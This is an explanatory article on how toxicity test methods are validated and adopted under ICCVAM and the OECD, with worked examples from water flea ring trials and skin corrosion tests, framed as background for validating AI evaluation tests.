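# Validation of toxicity test methods under ICCVAM and the OECD, and what its timelines imply for AI trigger tests

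## Regulatory toxicity tests and the bodies that validate them

A regulatory toxicity test checks whether a chemical can harm people, animals or the environment, and its result is used in a legal decision about that chemical. The decision may be about the chemical's hazard category, the warning on its label, or whether a firm may sell it. For most of the twentieth century, these tests meant dosing animals. Since the 1980s, regulators have also come to accept results from cell cultures, reconstructed human skin and computer models, but usually only after validation, which means showing that a method gives consistent results and predicts the harm it is meant to predict.

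A similar demand has come up in AI policy. Some proposals, and some AI developers' own safety frameworks, make obligations depend on the result of a test on an AI model. One suggestion is that the test should have to be validated before its result can bind a developer. Chemical regulators have worked with this kind of requirement since the late 1990s, so there is a record to study.

### One test and what it decides

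The acute oral toxicity test in rats is a simple example, and Birnbaum and Stokes (2010), in *ICCVAM*, call acute oral toxicity testing the most common safety test in the world. The laboratory gives rats a single dose by mouth and works out the LD50, the dose that would kill half of them, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A lower LD50 means a more toxic substance. The classical version used up to 200 animals per substance. Its replacement, the up-and-down procedure, uses seven on average, because the laboratory doses animals one after another, raising the next dose if the last animal lived and lowering it if the animal died.

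Regulators use the LD50 to assign a hazard category, choose the warning on the label, set exposure limits and decide what protective equipment workers need (Karmaus, Mansouri and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluation of Variability Across Rat Acute Oral Systemic Toxicity Studies*). A small difference in LD50 can change the hazard category. The United Nations classification system has a category boundary at 300 mg/kg, so a substance with an LD50 of 250 mg/kg falls in a more severe category than one with an LD50 of 350 mg/kg.

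The company that wants to sell the chemical normally commissions the test, often from a contract laboratory in another country. A regulator who reads the report did not observe the study, and has to trust both that the laboratory did what the report describes and that the procedure, properly carried out, reveals something about the hazard. Good laboratory practice, a quality system for safety studies, is meant to ensure that the report is accurate. It calls for a written study plan, a study director who answers for the whole study, archived raw data, and quality assurance by people who took no part in the work. Validation has to establish that the procedure itself is informative, since a laboratory could follow every rule of good laboratory practice while running a test that predicts nothing.

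### Mutual Acceptance of Data

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries, publishes more than 160 test guidelines, which are test methods that its members have adopted as international standards. In May 1981 its governing council adopted the *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981). Under this decision, data from one member country "shall be accepted in other Member countries" for purposes of assessment if the laboratory followed an OECD test guideline and good laboratory practice. Seven non-member countries also take part. The OECD's page *Testing of chemicals* estimates that the arrangement saves about €309 million a year, much of it by avoiding repeat tests.

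A receiving country must accept the study, but it decides for itself which data to require and how to interpret the results. Even so, a country that agrees to a new guideline must accept later studies that follow it from any laboratory in the system. This probably partly explains why national delegations want a good deal of evidence before they agree.

### What validation has to establish

The standard definitions come from *Guidance Document 34* (2005), in which the OECD explains how to validate a new or revised test and get it accepted internationally. It defines validation as establishing a test method's reliability and relevance for a specific purpose.

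Reliability is the extent to which a test gives the same result within one laboratory, between laboratories and over time, using the same protocol. Relevance is the extent to which the test correctly measures or predicts the effect of interest and is useful for its stated purpose. A test can be reliable without being relevant. For example, a thermometer gives very reproducible readings but can't show whether a liquid is poisonous.

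Assessors judge a new test's relevance by comparing its results with reference data, which are agreed values usually taken from an existing animal test and occasionally from people. When the test classifies substances as hazardous or harmless, sensitivity and specificity measure how well it matches the reference data. Sensitivity is the share of hazardous substances that the test flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it clears. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 substances, 40 hazardous and 60 harmless according to the reference data. If the new test flags 36 of the 40 and clears 45 of the 60, its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity is 75%.

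A regulator cannot judge from these two figures alone how likely a positive result is to be correct, because that also depends on how common hazardous substances are. In the example, the test flags 51 substances, 36 of them correctly, so about 70% of its positives are correct. If the same test were used on 1,000 substances of which only 40 were hazardous, it would still catch 36, but it would also flag 240 of the 960 harmless ones, and only about 13% of its positives would be correct. A validation study in which half the chemicals are hazardous can therefore overstate how reliable a test's positives will be when most of the substances it is used on are harmless.

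### Validated, adopted, accepted

People often fail to distinguish between the validation of a test, its adoption as a guideline, and a regulator's acceptance of data from it. *Critical appraisal of the european commission roadmap towards phasing out animal testing* (Čavoški, Holden and Lee, 2026) finds that the first two are conflated even in policy discussion.

Validation assesses how well a test performs for a given purpose. The glossary of the OECD's Guidance Document 34 defines a "validated" test as one whose validation studies are complete, even if it performs too poorly for the proposed use. The glossary reserves "valid" for tests with sufficient relevance and reliability for a defined purpose.

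OECD member countries adopt a method by making it a test guideline, and data produced with it then fall under Mutual Acceptance of Data. Some methods go through validation but are not adopted. Kojima (2025), in *History of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) test guidelines*, gives the example of the Bhas 42 assay, a test on cultured cells. The results of an international validation study were too weak to support a guideline, so the OECD published the method only as a guidance document, which does not oblige countries to accept the data.

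Acceptance happens when a regulator decides that the data are sufficient to answer the question about a particular substance. As Čavoški and colleagues point out, neither a validated method nor an OECD guideline guarantees this, and a regulator doesn't have to wait for either. Under REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, a company can submit data from a non-guideline method as part of a "weight of evidence" case, in which several incomplete lines of evidence together support a conclusion. American law likewise lets anyone submit a method or data directly to a federal agency. Some of the confusion arises because the OECD uses "regulatory acceptance" for an authority's general statement that a method may serve a given requirement, which falls short of relying on it in a specific case. Anyone who asks how long a test took to validate needs to know which of these events was counted as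 the end.

### Who does what

In the United States, the central body is the Interagency Coordinating Committee on the Validation of Alternative Methods (ICCVAM). An "alternative" method uses fewer animals, causes them less pain or distress, or replaces them. According to the ICCVAM website, the committee began as an ad hoc group that published a report on validation and regulatory acceptance in 1997. That same year, the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), set up a standing committee. Congress made it permanent through the *ICCVAM Authorization Act of 2000*, which named 15 member agencies, including the Environmental Protection Agency, the Food and Drug Administration and the Department of Defense.

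ICCVAM evaluates tests and makes recommendations, but it has no laboratories and neither develops tests nor runs validation studies, as Birnbaum and Stokes pointed out in reply to a critic. Companies, outside laboratories and the member agencies do that work. The committee reviews the evidence, organises peer review by outside scientists and sends its recommendation to the agencies, which have 180 days to respond. Under the Act, an agency must adopt the recommendation unless it finds that the test lacks biological relevance for its regulatory goal, that the data are less valuable scientifically than those from the current test, that the agency does not require that kind of testing, or that the test does not satisfactorily meet its needs. The last exception is broad, and Congress also left final authority with the agencies. In *15 Years Out*, Birnbaum (2013), writing as director of the institute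 that houses the committee, acknowledged that a method ICCVAM judged valid might still fail to meet an agency's specific needs.

A separate office, NICEATM (the National Toxicology Program Interagency Center for the Evaluation of Alternative Toxicological Methods), administers ICCVAM and gives it scientific support. Unlike ICCVAM, NICEATM conducts validation studies. The NIH made it a division of a new office in June 2026, according to a notice on NICEATM's *ICCVAM Public Forum* (2026) page.

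Unlike ICCVAM, the European Centre for the Validation of Alternative Methods (ECVAM) has its own laboratories and a large full-time staff. William Stokes, then director of NICEATM, compared the two bodies in *Alternative Test Models* (Weinhold 2008). He said that ECVAM's remit covered animal use in all research and testing, while ICCVAM evaluated only tests for regulatory use and took more public input. He added that many of the assays ECVAM recommended had not been accepted by European regulators. Stokes was responding to complaints that ICCVAM was slow, so his account is not disinterested, but the two bodies are clearly structured differently. ECVAM is part of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which EU law on laboratory animals now makes responsible for coordinating and taking part in validation.

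Japan's centre, JaCVAM, was established in November 2005 and is part of the National Institute of Health Sciences. Kojima traces its origin to a large Japanese validation study of eye irritation tests that the health ministry did not accept. The study covered only cosmetic ingredients and had no independent peer review. JaCVAM assesses the usefulness and limits of test methods, and contributes to validation studies where necessary. In 2009 it entered a cooperation agreement with ICCVAM, ECVAM and Health Canada, partly to avoid duplicating studies.

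At the OECD, the Working Group of the National Coordinators of the Test Guidelines Programme handles proposals for new guidelines. A member country's coordinator normally submits a proposal, though the European Commission and an industry association can also do so. The group circulates drafts to national experts for comment and works by consensus, so a country with doubts can delay a guideline.

Several organizations can share the work of developing, validating and adopting a test, as they did with one mouse test for skin allergy. The Daicel Corporation developed the method by modifying an existing test. A Japanese scientific society led the validation study, and ICCVAM independently reviewed the results. JaCVAM submitted the reports to the OECD, whose member countries adopted the guideline in 2010.

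### The older animal tests

Most of the animal tests that regulators rely on never went through a comparable validation process. The OECD acknowledges in Guidance Document 34 that many toxicity tests had been in routine use for years, that authorities and companies accept them without formal validation by present-day criteria, and that its own guidelines "are largely based upon such test methods". Two decades later, Karmaus, Kreutz and colleagues (2026) reach the same finding in *Perspectives on variability of in vivo toxicology studies*, that animal guideline studies mostly owe their place to historical precedent. In the United States, the 2000 Act requires agencies to determine that any "new or revised" test, explicitly including animal tests, is valid before they require or recommend it. This requirement does not apply to old tests. Since those mostly use animals and many of the new ones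 do not, the burden falls largely on non-animal methods.

Guidance Document 34 defends the older tests on the grounds that long use is itself a kind of evidence. They have informed decisions about chemicals for decades, and some had been through collaborative studies before anyone harmonised the validation criteria. Ecotoxicologists, who study effects on wildlife and ecosystems, had long run ring trials, in which several laboratories test the same substances with the same protocol. The OECD also holds that a test deserves more confidence the more directly it observes the effect of concern, and poisoning in a rat is closer to poisoning in a person than damage to cells in a dish is. Suspending every unvalidated test would also leave regulators with very little to go on in the meantime. On this view it is reasonable to ask more of a replacement, because a bad one would reduce existing protection.

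Critics call this a double standard, and their best evidence is that the older tests often fail to reproduce their own results. In a 2022 study of the rat LD50, Karmaus and colleagues collected 7,574 results for 2,441 chemicals, with at least two separate entries for each. A repeat study put a chemical in the same hazard category only about 60% of the time. They also estimated a margin of uncertainty of ±0.24 log10 units, or a factor of about 1.7 in either direction. A measured LD50 of 400 mg/kg is therefore compatible with values from roughly 230 to 700 mg/kg, which fall on both sides of the category boundary at 300 mg/kg. A 2026 review by Karmaus and colleagues found comparable problems in studies that dose animals repeatedly over weeks or months. Findings agreed 69% of the time on average, and as rarely as 38.5% for some combinations of species, study type and organ.

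These figures come from old records, which differ in rat strain, feed and other details that the databases often omit. A modern validation study gives every laboratory the same protocol and often the same coded samples, so a 60% match in the old records is not directly comparable with, say, an 85% match in a ring trial. The 2026 review does not estimate how well the animal tests could do under the best conditions, but the figures do describe the data that regulators have actually used. They also measure only reliability, and a fairly noisy test could still be the best available guide to human poisoning.

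Long use seems to be better evidence of relevance for some tests than for others. Experience can correct a test only if someone eventually learns what the chemical did to people. Accidents sometimes reveal this for acute poisons, but people usually don't find out when a chemical slightly raises the risk of cancer after thirty years, so a wrong test could stay in use for a very long time without anyone noticing. Guidance Document 34 partly acknowledges this problem. It lists two existing guidelines, for harm to the developing fetus and for harm to the nervous system, as reliable tests but says assessors have only partly examined their relevance, and it recommends periodic review of such tests.

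The exemption also affects new methods, because the older tests supply the reference data they are judged against. If two rat studies agree on a chemical's category 60% of the time, a new method that matches a rat study as well as a second rat study does would score about 60%, and an assessor who did not know the history would think it was a poor test.

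## What Guidance Document 34 requires, step by step

Guidance Document 34 sets out criteria that most older animal tests never had to meet. The OECD took almost ten years to agree on them.

### From Solna to publication

In October 1994 the national coordinators who run the OECD's test guideline programme decided to harmonise the validation schemes that European and American groups had published. Fifty people from governments, industry and animal welfare organisations met in Solna, Sweden, in January 1996 to do this. According to the workshop's final report, OECD (1996), they took their criteria largely from nine earlier documents. One was an October 1995 draft of ICCVAM's 1997 report, and the OECD later used the finished report as a source for Guidance Document 34. The OECD's criteria therefore overlap heavily with ICCVAM's, but the overlap isn't independent evidence that the criteria are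 right.

The Solna participants recommended that the OECD expand their principles into a full guidance document, and work on it began in 1998. The OECD circulated a first draft in late 2001, and participants at a Stockholm conference in March 2002 made 40 recommendations for changing it. Many of them felt that the draft dealt poorly with two controversial subjects: how to turn a test's raw result into a conclusion, and when to use data from people.

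A second draft followed in October 2003, and ICCVAM objected to much of it. Its main complaint, in *Comments on the Revised (October 2003) Draft Guidance Document No. 34* (2004), was that the OECD seemed to be making itself a validation authority. The same organisation would then run a validation study, judge it and adopt the test, and member countries would have to accept the resulting data. American law keeps these roles separate. ICCVAM also doubted that some agencies could validate most of their tests under the proposed procedure, especially those that regulate vaccines and other biological products, where a test may suit only a single product.

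Experts settled the remaining disputes at a meeting in Bethesda, Maryland, in October 2004, and the OECD published the document on 18 August 2005. ICCVAM got part of what it wanted. The final text recognises bodies such as ICCVAM and ECVAM as organisers of peer review and includes five worked examples, but it still lets the OECD sponsor validation studies and coordinate peer review.

### The principles and the acceptance criteria

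The core of the document is the eight Solna principles. In plain words, the sponsor of a new test, meaning the organisation that puts it forward, has to:

1. explain why the test is needed, both scientifically and for regulation;
2. explain how the thing it measures relates to the toxic effect in a living organism, and state its limits (cultured cells may not break a chemical down as a body would, for example);
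3. publish a detailed protocol, including the rules for analysing data and reaching a decision, and submit the results to independent scientific review;
4. show how much results vary within a laboratory, between laboratories and over time;
5. demonstrate the test on a series of reference chemicals, preferably under code so that technicians don't know what they are testing;
6. compare its results with existing toxicity data and with information from the species of concern;
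7. make all the data available for review;
8. normally, produce the data under good laboratory practice.

The principles set no minimum number of chemicals or laboratories and no pass mark, and the OECD leaves the necessary level of assurance to case-by-case judgment. According to the Solna report, tests for cancer or harm to the developing fetus need more assurance. Less is enough if the health effect is minor, if the test is a screen and a later, fuller test would catch what it misses, or if the test slightly modifies an accepted method.

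A test that satisfies all eight principles must also meet separate criteria for regulatory acceptance. Its data must be at least as useful for assessing risk as data from existing methods, so that protection does not fall. The sponsor must have tried it on the kinds of product the agency regulates, such as pesticides or cosmetics. Any properly equipped laboratory should be able to run it, at a cost low enough that people are likely to use it. The Solna report gave six such criteria, and Guidance Document 34 added a transparent and independent peer review.

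These steps are guidance, and the document uses "should" far more often than "must". It states that completing validation and peer review before the OECD considers a test is "currently not a requirement". In practice the steps are less optional than this suggests, since *Avoiding a reproducibility crisis in regulatory toxicology* (Jacobs, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) describes formal validation as the prerequisite for a new method to become a test guideline.

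### One imaginary test

Suppose a university laboratory has invented a test for liver damage. Technicians grow human liver cells in small wells, add a chemical at increasing concentrations, and find the concentration that kills half the cells within 24 hours. The laboratory wants regulators to accept the test in place of a rat study.

**Definition and purpose.** The sponsor must first decide what the test is for. A screening test only has to sort chemicals for further study, but a replacement must perform at least as well as the test it replaces. Our laboratory has chosen to propose a replacement, which is harder to validate. It also needs a prediction model, the fixed rule that turns a reading into a classification. For example, the rule might classify a chemical as toxic to the liver if it kills half the cells at less than 100 micromoles per litre. The laboratory must also state which chemicals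 the test works for (its applicability domain).

The project can end here if no regulator has a use for the answer. Patents can also be an obstacle, because the OECD will not adopt a guideline that requires one company's patented instrument or process. A sponsor may be able to avoid this problem by describing the method generically and stating how well any version of it must perform.

In **prevalidation**, the laboratory refines its protocol and repeats the test until it knows how much the results vary. It sets acceptable ranges for the results from controls, which are substances with a known effect or none, so that later users can recognise a failed run. The sponsor can then proceed to a ring trial, go back to development or abandon the test. Occasionally the existing evidence is strong enough for the test to go to independent assessment without a ring trial.

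Many tests get stuck at this point because their developers move on too early. The OECD warns that a test may perform well in the laboratory that developed it, or on a narrow range of chemicals, and then do worse in a validation study.

**Transfer.** At least one laboratory that did not help invent the test then tries to run it from the written protocol. Jacobs and colleagues collected cases that went wrong at this step, often for mundane reasons. One test on embryonic stem cells needed clusters of cells to float freely in a dish. Laboratories ordered the dishes from the specified supplier under the same order number, but the clusters kept sticking to the bottom, probably because the manufacturer sterilised dishes for the American market differently. In another study, an experienced laboratory got different results from the others because it had added a treatment without telling them. The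 treatment helped cells grow but also made them less sensitive to the control chemical.

Training corrected the second problem. The first is more worrying because those laboratories had followed the protocol, which was incomplete. The protocol could hardly have listed the sterilisation method as a critical detail before anyone had seen the test fail without it.

**Choosing the chemicals.** A management team, ideally with advice from regulators, selects the substances for the ring trial. The set should include harmful and harmless substances, effects from strong to weak, and good reference data for each substance. The OECD recommends limiting the number of chemicals whose hazard is obvious without a biological test, such as an extremely strong acid in a test for skin corrosion. A set full of easy cases would presumably make almost any method look good.

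Human data would be the best reference for our liver test. But poisoning records mostly cover chemicals that did harm, and without known harmless chemicals the team cannot work out how often the test raises a false alarm. The team would probably use rat data instead. If too few chemicals have reliable data, the study stalls, or someone has to do new animal experiments to validate a test meant to replace them. The Solna report allowed such experiments in exceptional cases, and three participants objected in letters that the OECD printed with the report.

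**Coding.** Someone independent of the testing laboratories replaces the chemicals' names with codes. Because some samples may be dangerous, each laboratory receives the safety information in sealed envelopes, to open only in an emergency. At the end of the study, it returns every envelope and explains in writing why it opened any of them. Coding rarely stops a test, but without it critics can object that technicians knew which answer to expect.

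**Fixing the acceptance criteria.** Before the trial starts, the team writes down its statistical methods, its prediction model and how much disagreement between results it will accept. Guidance Document 34 sets no figures for this, so each study chooses its own. For tests that give a yes/no result, Jacobs and colleagues cite targets of 85% agreement between repeat tests within a laboratory and 80% between laboratories.

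If the team did not commit to a decision rule in advance, it could choose whichever cut-off made the test look best. Guidance Document 34 still allows the team to refine the rule if the study shows a need, provided it documents and justifies the change. But a rule adjusted to fit 24 chemicals will usually fit those better than new ones, so its accuracy on the original set is no longer a fair estimate. A careful sponsor would check the new rule on fresh chemicals.

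Three or four laboratories are often enough for the ring trial. In a large study, they might receive only ten chemicals at first. The managers then inspect the records and release the rest of the samples to the laboratories that are following the protocol. A laboratory that performs badly has to correct its work or leave the trial.

The test itself fails if competent laboratories still disagree. This happened to a test that used breast cancer cells to detect substances that block oestrogen. Laboratories agreed on 14 of 26 results (54%), and work on the test ended in 2012. In an early round for a test of DNA damage in live animals, two laboratories got negative results for the positive control, a substance that should always test positive, but the organisers improved the protocol and continued.

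There is some dispute about which laboratories to include in a validation trial. In its 2004 comments, ICCVAM warned that an inexperienced laboratory could make a test appear less reproducible than it is. That concern is fair when the aim is to measure the method itself. But once the OECD has adopted a guideline, any laboratory working under good laboratory practice can use it, even one that has never run the test before, so a trial limited to experienced laboratories may overstate how consistent everyday results will be.

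**Analysis.** Statisticians, preferably independent ones, compare the laboratories' results with each other and then compare the classifications with the reference data. Our test could pass the first comparison and fail the second if every laboratory agreed that a chemical was harmless but the rat studies showed liver damage. The sponsor might then redesign the test, drop it, or restrict it to the chemicals on which it works. If the sponsor submits the test, it has to include the unsuccessful studies too.

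**Peer review.** A panel of scientists who had no part in the work and no stake in the result examines the whole file. Panel members need not agree, but their report should record any dissent. They may conclude that the data are insufficient or support only a narrower use. The sponsor then makes the final decision at this stage on whether to approve the panel's recommendations and whether the test counts as validated. The main protections against a biased sponsor are that the panel's report should be public and that regulators make their own judgment afterwards.

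**Draft guideline and adoption.** An expert group turns the protocol into a draft guideline. The group has to separate the details a laboratory must follow from those it may leave to professional judgment. If the experts can't agree about a detail, the OECD suggests running a study to see whether it matters. A draft can be too specific as well as too vague, which is the main reason two skin corrosion tests were not agreed on at first.

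National coordinators then gather comments from their countries. Regulators can raise questions beyond reliability and relevance, and the OECD advises sponsors to involve them from the planning stage, when sponsors can still add a class of chemicals to the trial. The OECD adopts the guideline if the coordinators reach consensus. Otherwise, the liver test has no international standing, even though it may have passed every scientific stage.

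### Using data that already exist

The liver test went through prospective validation, in which the sponsor designs new experiments. Retrospective validation assesses a test using existing studies, and it suits methods with a long history. It saves time and animals, but the assessors need the original protocols and raw data, which journal articles often leave out. They also have to decide whether to pool results from slightly different versions of a protocol.

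Most cases need a mixture of the two. To organise it, researchers at ECVAM proposed a modular approach in 2004 that divides the evidence into seven parts: the test's definition, reproducibility within a laboratory, transfer to other laboratories, reproducibility between laboratories, predictive capacity (how accurately it predicts the reference results), applicability domain, and performance standards. A sponsor can complete the modules in any order and use old data for some, but must have all seven at the end. Our laboratory might already have years of records on its own repeat tests and need a new trial only for the comparison between laboratories.

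The last module, performance standards, is for developers of similar tests. It sets out the essential features a similar test must share, a minimum list of reference chemicals, and the accuracy and reliability the test must achieve on them. A second company's liver cells could then go through a much shorter catch-up validation, like the one ECVAM had already supported for a human skin model used to test for corrosion. One weakness is that the list is public, so a developer could adjust a new test until it gave the right answers for those chemicals. The OECD explicitly prohibits the use of chemicals from the test's development only among those the developer adds to the list.

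### The water flea ring trial

One of the OECD's worked examples shows how a ring trial measures reliability when the result is a number. It uses a reproduction test on the water flea *Daphnia magna*, a small freshwater crustacean. A laboratory keeps young females in water containing a chemical for 21 days and counts their living offspring. One result is the EC50, which here means the concentration that halves the number of offspring.

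The OECD adopted its first guideline for the *Daphnia magna* reproduction test in April 1984. A year later, 37 laboratories in 13 countries took part in a European ring test based on a revision of that guideline, and their results varied unacceptably. From 1990, researchers investigated possible causes, including the fleas' genetic type, their food and the water they lived in. A pilot trial with 36 laboratories followed in 1992, and the final trial in 1994 involved 48 laboratories in 16 member countries and the Czech Republic. Participants discussed the results at a workshop at Sheffield University in March 1995, and the workshop report is part of the OECD's *Report of the Final Ring Test of the Daphnia magna Reproduction Test*. After more redrafting, the OECD adopted the replacement, Test Guideline 211, in September 1998. It therefore took 14 years to replace the first guideline with a satisfactory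 one, and regulators knew about the problem for most of that time.

The final trial used 3,4-dichloroaniline (an industrial chemical), cadmium chloride and phenol. Results for dichloroaniline were fairly consistent, with about half of the values within a factor of two of each other and over 90% within a factor of eight. For a more precise measure, statisticians used results from the laboratories that had repeated the dichloroaniline test to estimate how far apart two EC50 results must be before the difference is probably more than chance.

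The calculation starts from the random error in a single result. Call its standard deviation *s*, so that its variance is *s*². When one subtracts one independent result from another, the variances add up, and the difference has a variance of 2*s*² and a standard deviation of √2 × *s*. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 95% of differences lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. The limit is therefore

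1.96 × √2 × *s* = 2.77 × *s*, or about 2.8 × *s*.

Within one laboratory the variance was 12.36, so *s* was about 3.5 µg/L and the limit was 2.8 × 3.5, or roughly 10 µg/L. Between laboratories the variance was 38.40, so *s* was 6.2 µg/L. Multiplying that by 2.8 gives 17.4 µg/L, but the OECD reports a limit of 20 µg/L. The OECD probably added the two variances, because results from different laboratories reflect both within-laboratory and between-laboratory variation. The sum is 50.76, its square root is 7.1, and 2.8 times that is just under 20.

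Suppose one study of dichloroaniline gives an EC50 of 40 µg/L and another gives 55 µg/L. If both come from the same laboratory, the gap is larger than chance would normally produce. If they come from different laboratories, a regulator can't rule out that the change of laboratory alone explains the gap. A ring trial that establishes how much results normally vary within and between laboratories is useful because people can use those limits to interpret later results.

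However, only ten of the 48 laboratories supplied the repeat tests behind these limits, and only for one chemical. A limit in µg/L is also of little use for a substance that affects water fleas at a thousand times the concentration. The trial measured only reliability. Nobody calculated the test's accuracy, because ecotoxicologists have no generally accepted reference value for such a test. The argument for the test's relevance is that it directly measures harm to a freshwater animal. The peer review was also not independent by the standards of 2005, since only the workshop participants reviewed the results.

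### What 24 yes/no answers can prove

Many newer tests produce a classification, and a ring trial of classifications gives much less information per chemical. Jacobs and colleagues report that validation studies for skin and eye irritation used up to 24 chemicals per laboratory. If our liver test went through a trial of that size and the laboratories classified 20 of the 24 chemicals alike, agreement would be 83%, and the test would pass the customary target of 80%.

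The target is meant to describe how the test will behave on chemicals in general, and 24 chemicals are only a sample of those. Let *p* be the true rate of agreement, and assume that it applies to each chemical independently. The probability of exactly *k* agreements among 24 chemicals is then

C(24, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(24 − *k*),

where C(24, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* chemicals out of 24. To find the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, one looks for the value of *p* at which 20 or more agreements would occur only 2.5% of the time. That value is 62.6%. At the upper end, 20 or fewer agreements would occur only 2.5% of the time, which gives 95.3%. So the trial is compatible with an excellent test, and also with one on which laboratories disagree about more than a third of all chemicals.

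The same formula shows how often a trial with this pass mark gives a misleading result. A test needs 20 agreements to reach 80%. A test with a true agreement rate of only 70% still has an 11% chance of passing. One with a true rate of exactly 80% passes 46% of the time, and a good test with a true rate of 90% fails about 9% of the time.

With 24 chemicals, the lower end of the interval is above 80% only if the laboratories agree on all 24; agreement on 23 gives 78.9%. If the observed agreement were still 83%, the trial would need about 550 chemicals to clear 80%. Agreement between laboratories can be measured without reference data, so a sponsor could in principle find that many substances, but few sponsors could afford to test them all in three laboratories.

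Even this calculation is generous, because it treats the chemicals as a random sample. A management team chooses them, and its choice affects the score. Chemicals close to the cut-off are most likely to fall on different sides of it in different laboratories, so a team that included many of them would see less agreement than one that chose mostly clear cases, even with the same test and technicians.

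Jacobs and colleagues want ring trials to compare the underlying measurements wherever a test produces them. With our cut-off of 100 micromoles per litre, two laboratories that measured 99 and 101 would count as disagreeing, while two that measured 5 and 95 would count as agreeing. Comparing the measurements themselves would avoid both errors and can require fewer chemicals. For a recent test on fish gill cells, five laboratories each tested six chemicals three times. If regulators later moved the cut-off, the sponsor could also reanalyse the old data instead of repeating the trial. A revision of Guidance Document 34 has been on the OECD's work plan since April 2023, and Jacobs and colleagues hope it will include guidance on this kind of trial.

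Testing a handful of chemicals can show whether laboratories obtain the same results. The sponsor still needs many chemicals with trustworthy reference data to show whether those results predict liver damage across the hundreds of substances a regulator may have to classify, though not every laboratory has to test the full set.

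## Skin corrosion tests: an accepted test that failed its blind trial

Skin corrosion tests were among the first non-animal methods to go through every stage from prevalidation to an OECD guideline. An American regulator accepted one of them, Skin², before it had gone through a formal blind trial.

A corrosive chemical destroys skin permanently, whereas an irritant causes inflammation that heals. Regulators need to know which chemicals are corrosive so that firms label them, workers protect themselves and carriers use suitable packaging. In the traditional test, a technician clips the fur from a rabbit's back, applies 0.5 ml of a liquid or 0.5 g of a solid to about 6 cm² of skin, and covers it with a gauze patch. If the technician expects a severe reaction, they use three patches on a single rabbit, remove them after three minutes, one hour and four hours, and stop the test as soon as the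 skin shows corrosion.

These times also determine how a chemical may be transported. Under the United Nations transport rules, a substance that corrodes skin after three minutes belongs to packing group I, the most dangerous. A substance that takes an hour belongs to group II, and one that takes four hours belongs to group III.

### How cell survival reveals corrosion

Corrosive chemicals damage skin in two main ways, according to the OECD. Strong acids and alkalis break down the outer barrier and the living cells beneath it. Other substances pass quickly through the barrier and poison the cells. Since living cells die in both cases, a laboratory can detect corrosion by measuring cell survival, provided the cells lie under a realistic barrier. A reconstructed human skin model has such a barrier because its manufacturer grows human skin cells in layers until the top layer resembles the dead,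 hardened surface of normal skin.

EPISKIN, a French product, is one such model. A technician puts the chemical on separate pieces of tissue for three minutes, one hour and four hours, rinses it off, and adds a yellow dye. Living cells turn the dye blue, so the amount of blue shows how many cells survived. Under ECVAM's *INVITTOX protocol*, the result depends on how long the chemical takes to reduce cell survival below 35%. In its 2002 evaluation, ICCVAM wrongly described this cut-off as a 35% decrease in survival. A laboratory that relied on that description would call a chemical corrosive when almost 65% of the cells were still alive.

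Two other tests were candidates at the same time. One measures the electrical resistance of skin discs from killed young rats, which drops below 5 kilo-ohms when a chemical destroys the skin's barrier. The other, Corrositex, is a cell-free test that measures how long a chemical takes to break through an artificial membrane.

### Fifty chemicals, then sixty better ones

ECVAM first organised a prevalidation study of the rat skin test, Corrositex and Skin², which was another reconstructed skin model. The study probably ran in 1993–1994. The OECD gives those dates in one passage and 1994–1995 in another, but ECVAM's scientific committee also gave the earlier dates in 1998, and the results came out in 1995.

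Two or three laboratories ran each test on 50 coded chemicals, 25 of them corrosive. With Skin², one laboratory flagged 24 of the 25 corrosives, another 21 and the third only 16. The test also failed to sort corrosives reliably by packing group, even though the US Department of Transportation had accepted it in 1994 with a decision rule for doing so. The department had relied on the producer's in-house data. Still, the reviewers thought all three tests promising enough for a formal trial once their developers had refined them.

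The reference data also needed improvement, because some of the 50 classifications came from manufacturers or hazard data sheets. For the formal trial, an independent subcommittee accepted only chemicals with at least one original report of an animal study. It also avoided filling the set with easy cases such as extreme acids and alkalis. Finding and buying 60 suitable chemicals took almost a year.

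### The formal trial

The formal trial covered the three earlier tests and EPISKIN, and three laboratories ran each test. The laboratories received ten coded chemicals in June 1996 and the other 50 in September, after completing the first phase satisfactorily. They had to submit their results to ECVAM before anyone broke the code. This precaution was sensible because four of the five people managing the study came from the lead laboratories, and each of the four was responsible for one of the competing tests.

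The OECD describes the set as 30 corrosives and 30 non-corrosives, but ECVAM's own breakdown by chemical class adds up to 27 and 33. The published results fit the second count. Each of three laboratories ran EPISKIN three times on each chemical, which gives nine results per chemical, or 27 × 9 = 243 for the corrosives and 33 × 9 = 297 for the rest. EPISKIN was positive in 201 of the 243 runs on corrosives and negative in 237 of the 297 others:

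sensitivity = 201 ÷ 243 = 82.7%

specificity = 237 ÷ 297 = 79.8%

A simpler version of the decision rule gave 81% and 80%. Skin² had a specificity of 100% but a sensitivity of only 43%. Of 30 corrosives, EPISKIN would miss five or six and Skin² about 17.

All of Skin²'s errors were missed corrosives, which can reach workers without a warning on the drum. That is more dangerous than a false alarm, which leads a shipper to use unnecessary packaging. The producer's customers would have had little reason to complain, because the errors were all in their favour.

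ECVAM's scientific committee endorsed EPISKIN and the rat skin test in March 1998. ICCVAM says that the managers had agreed in advance to accept no more than 20% false negatives and 20% false positives, and that both tests met these criteria. But EPISKIN gave 60 false positives in 297 runs, or 20.2%, and the rat skin test gave 54 in 196, or 28%. Either ICCVAM simplified the criteria or the managers applied them loosely. The rat skin test's false negative rate was lower, at 12%.

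EPISKIN's performance also differed between types of chemical, which the overall figures did not show. When ICCVAM scored each chemical by the majority of its results, EPISKIN identified all 11 corrosive acids but only 6 of 10 corrosive bases. With so few bases, its true sensitivity for them could be anywhere between about 26% and 88%. ECVAM still concluded that EPISKIN worked for every class in the trial, but ICCVAM was more doubtful about the classes with few chemicals.

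Agreement between laboratories was good, though the OECD's description of it as "almost 100%" is generous. All nine EPISKIN results agreed for 42 of the 60 chemicals. For another seven, the three laboratories' median results agreed. For the other 11, at least one laboratory differed from the others or results crossed a category boundary in several laboratories.

### Why ten seconds was too short

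ECVAM tested Skin² with the protocol the Department of Transportation had accepted, in which the chemical stays on the tissue for only ten seconds. In the rabbit test, it can stay on the skin for up to four hours. Of the 27 corrosives in the trial, ICCVAM lists only five in packing group I. Most of the others needed more than three minutes to destroy a rabbit's skin.

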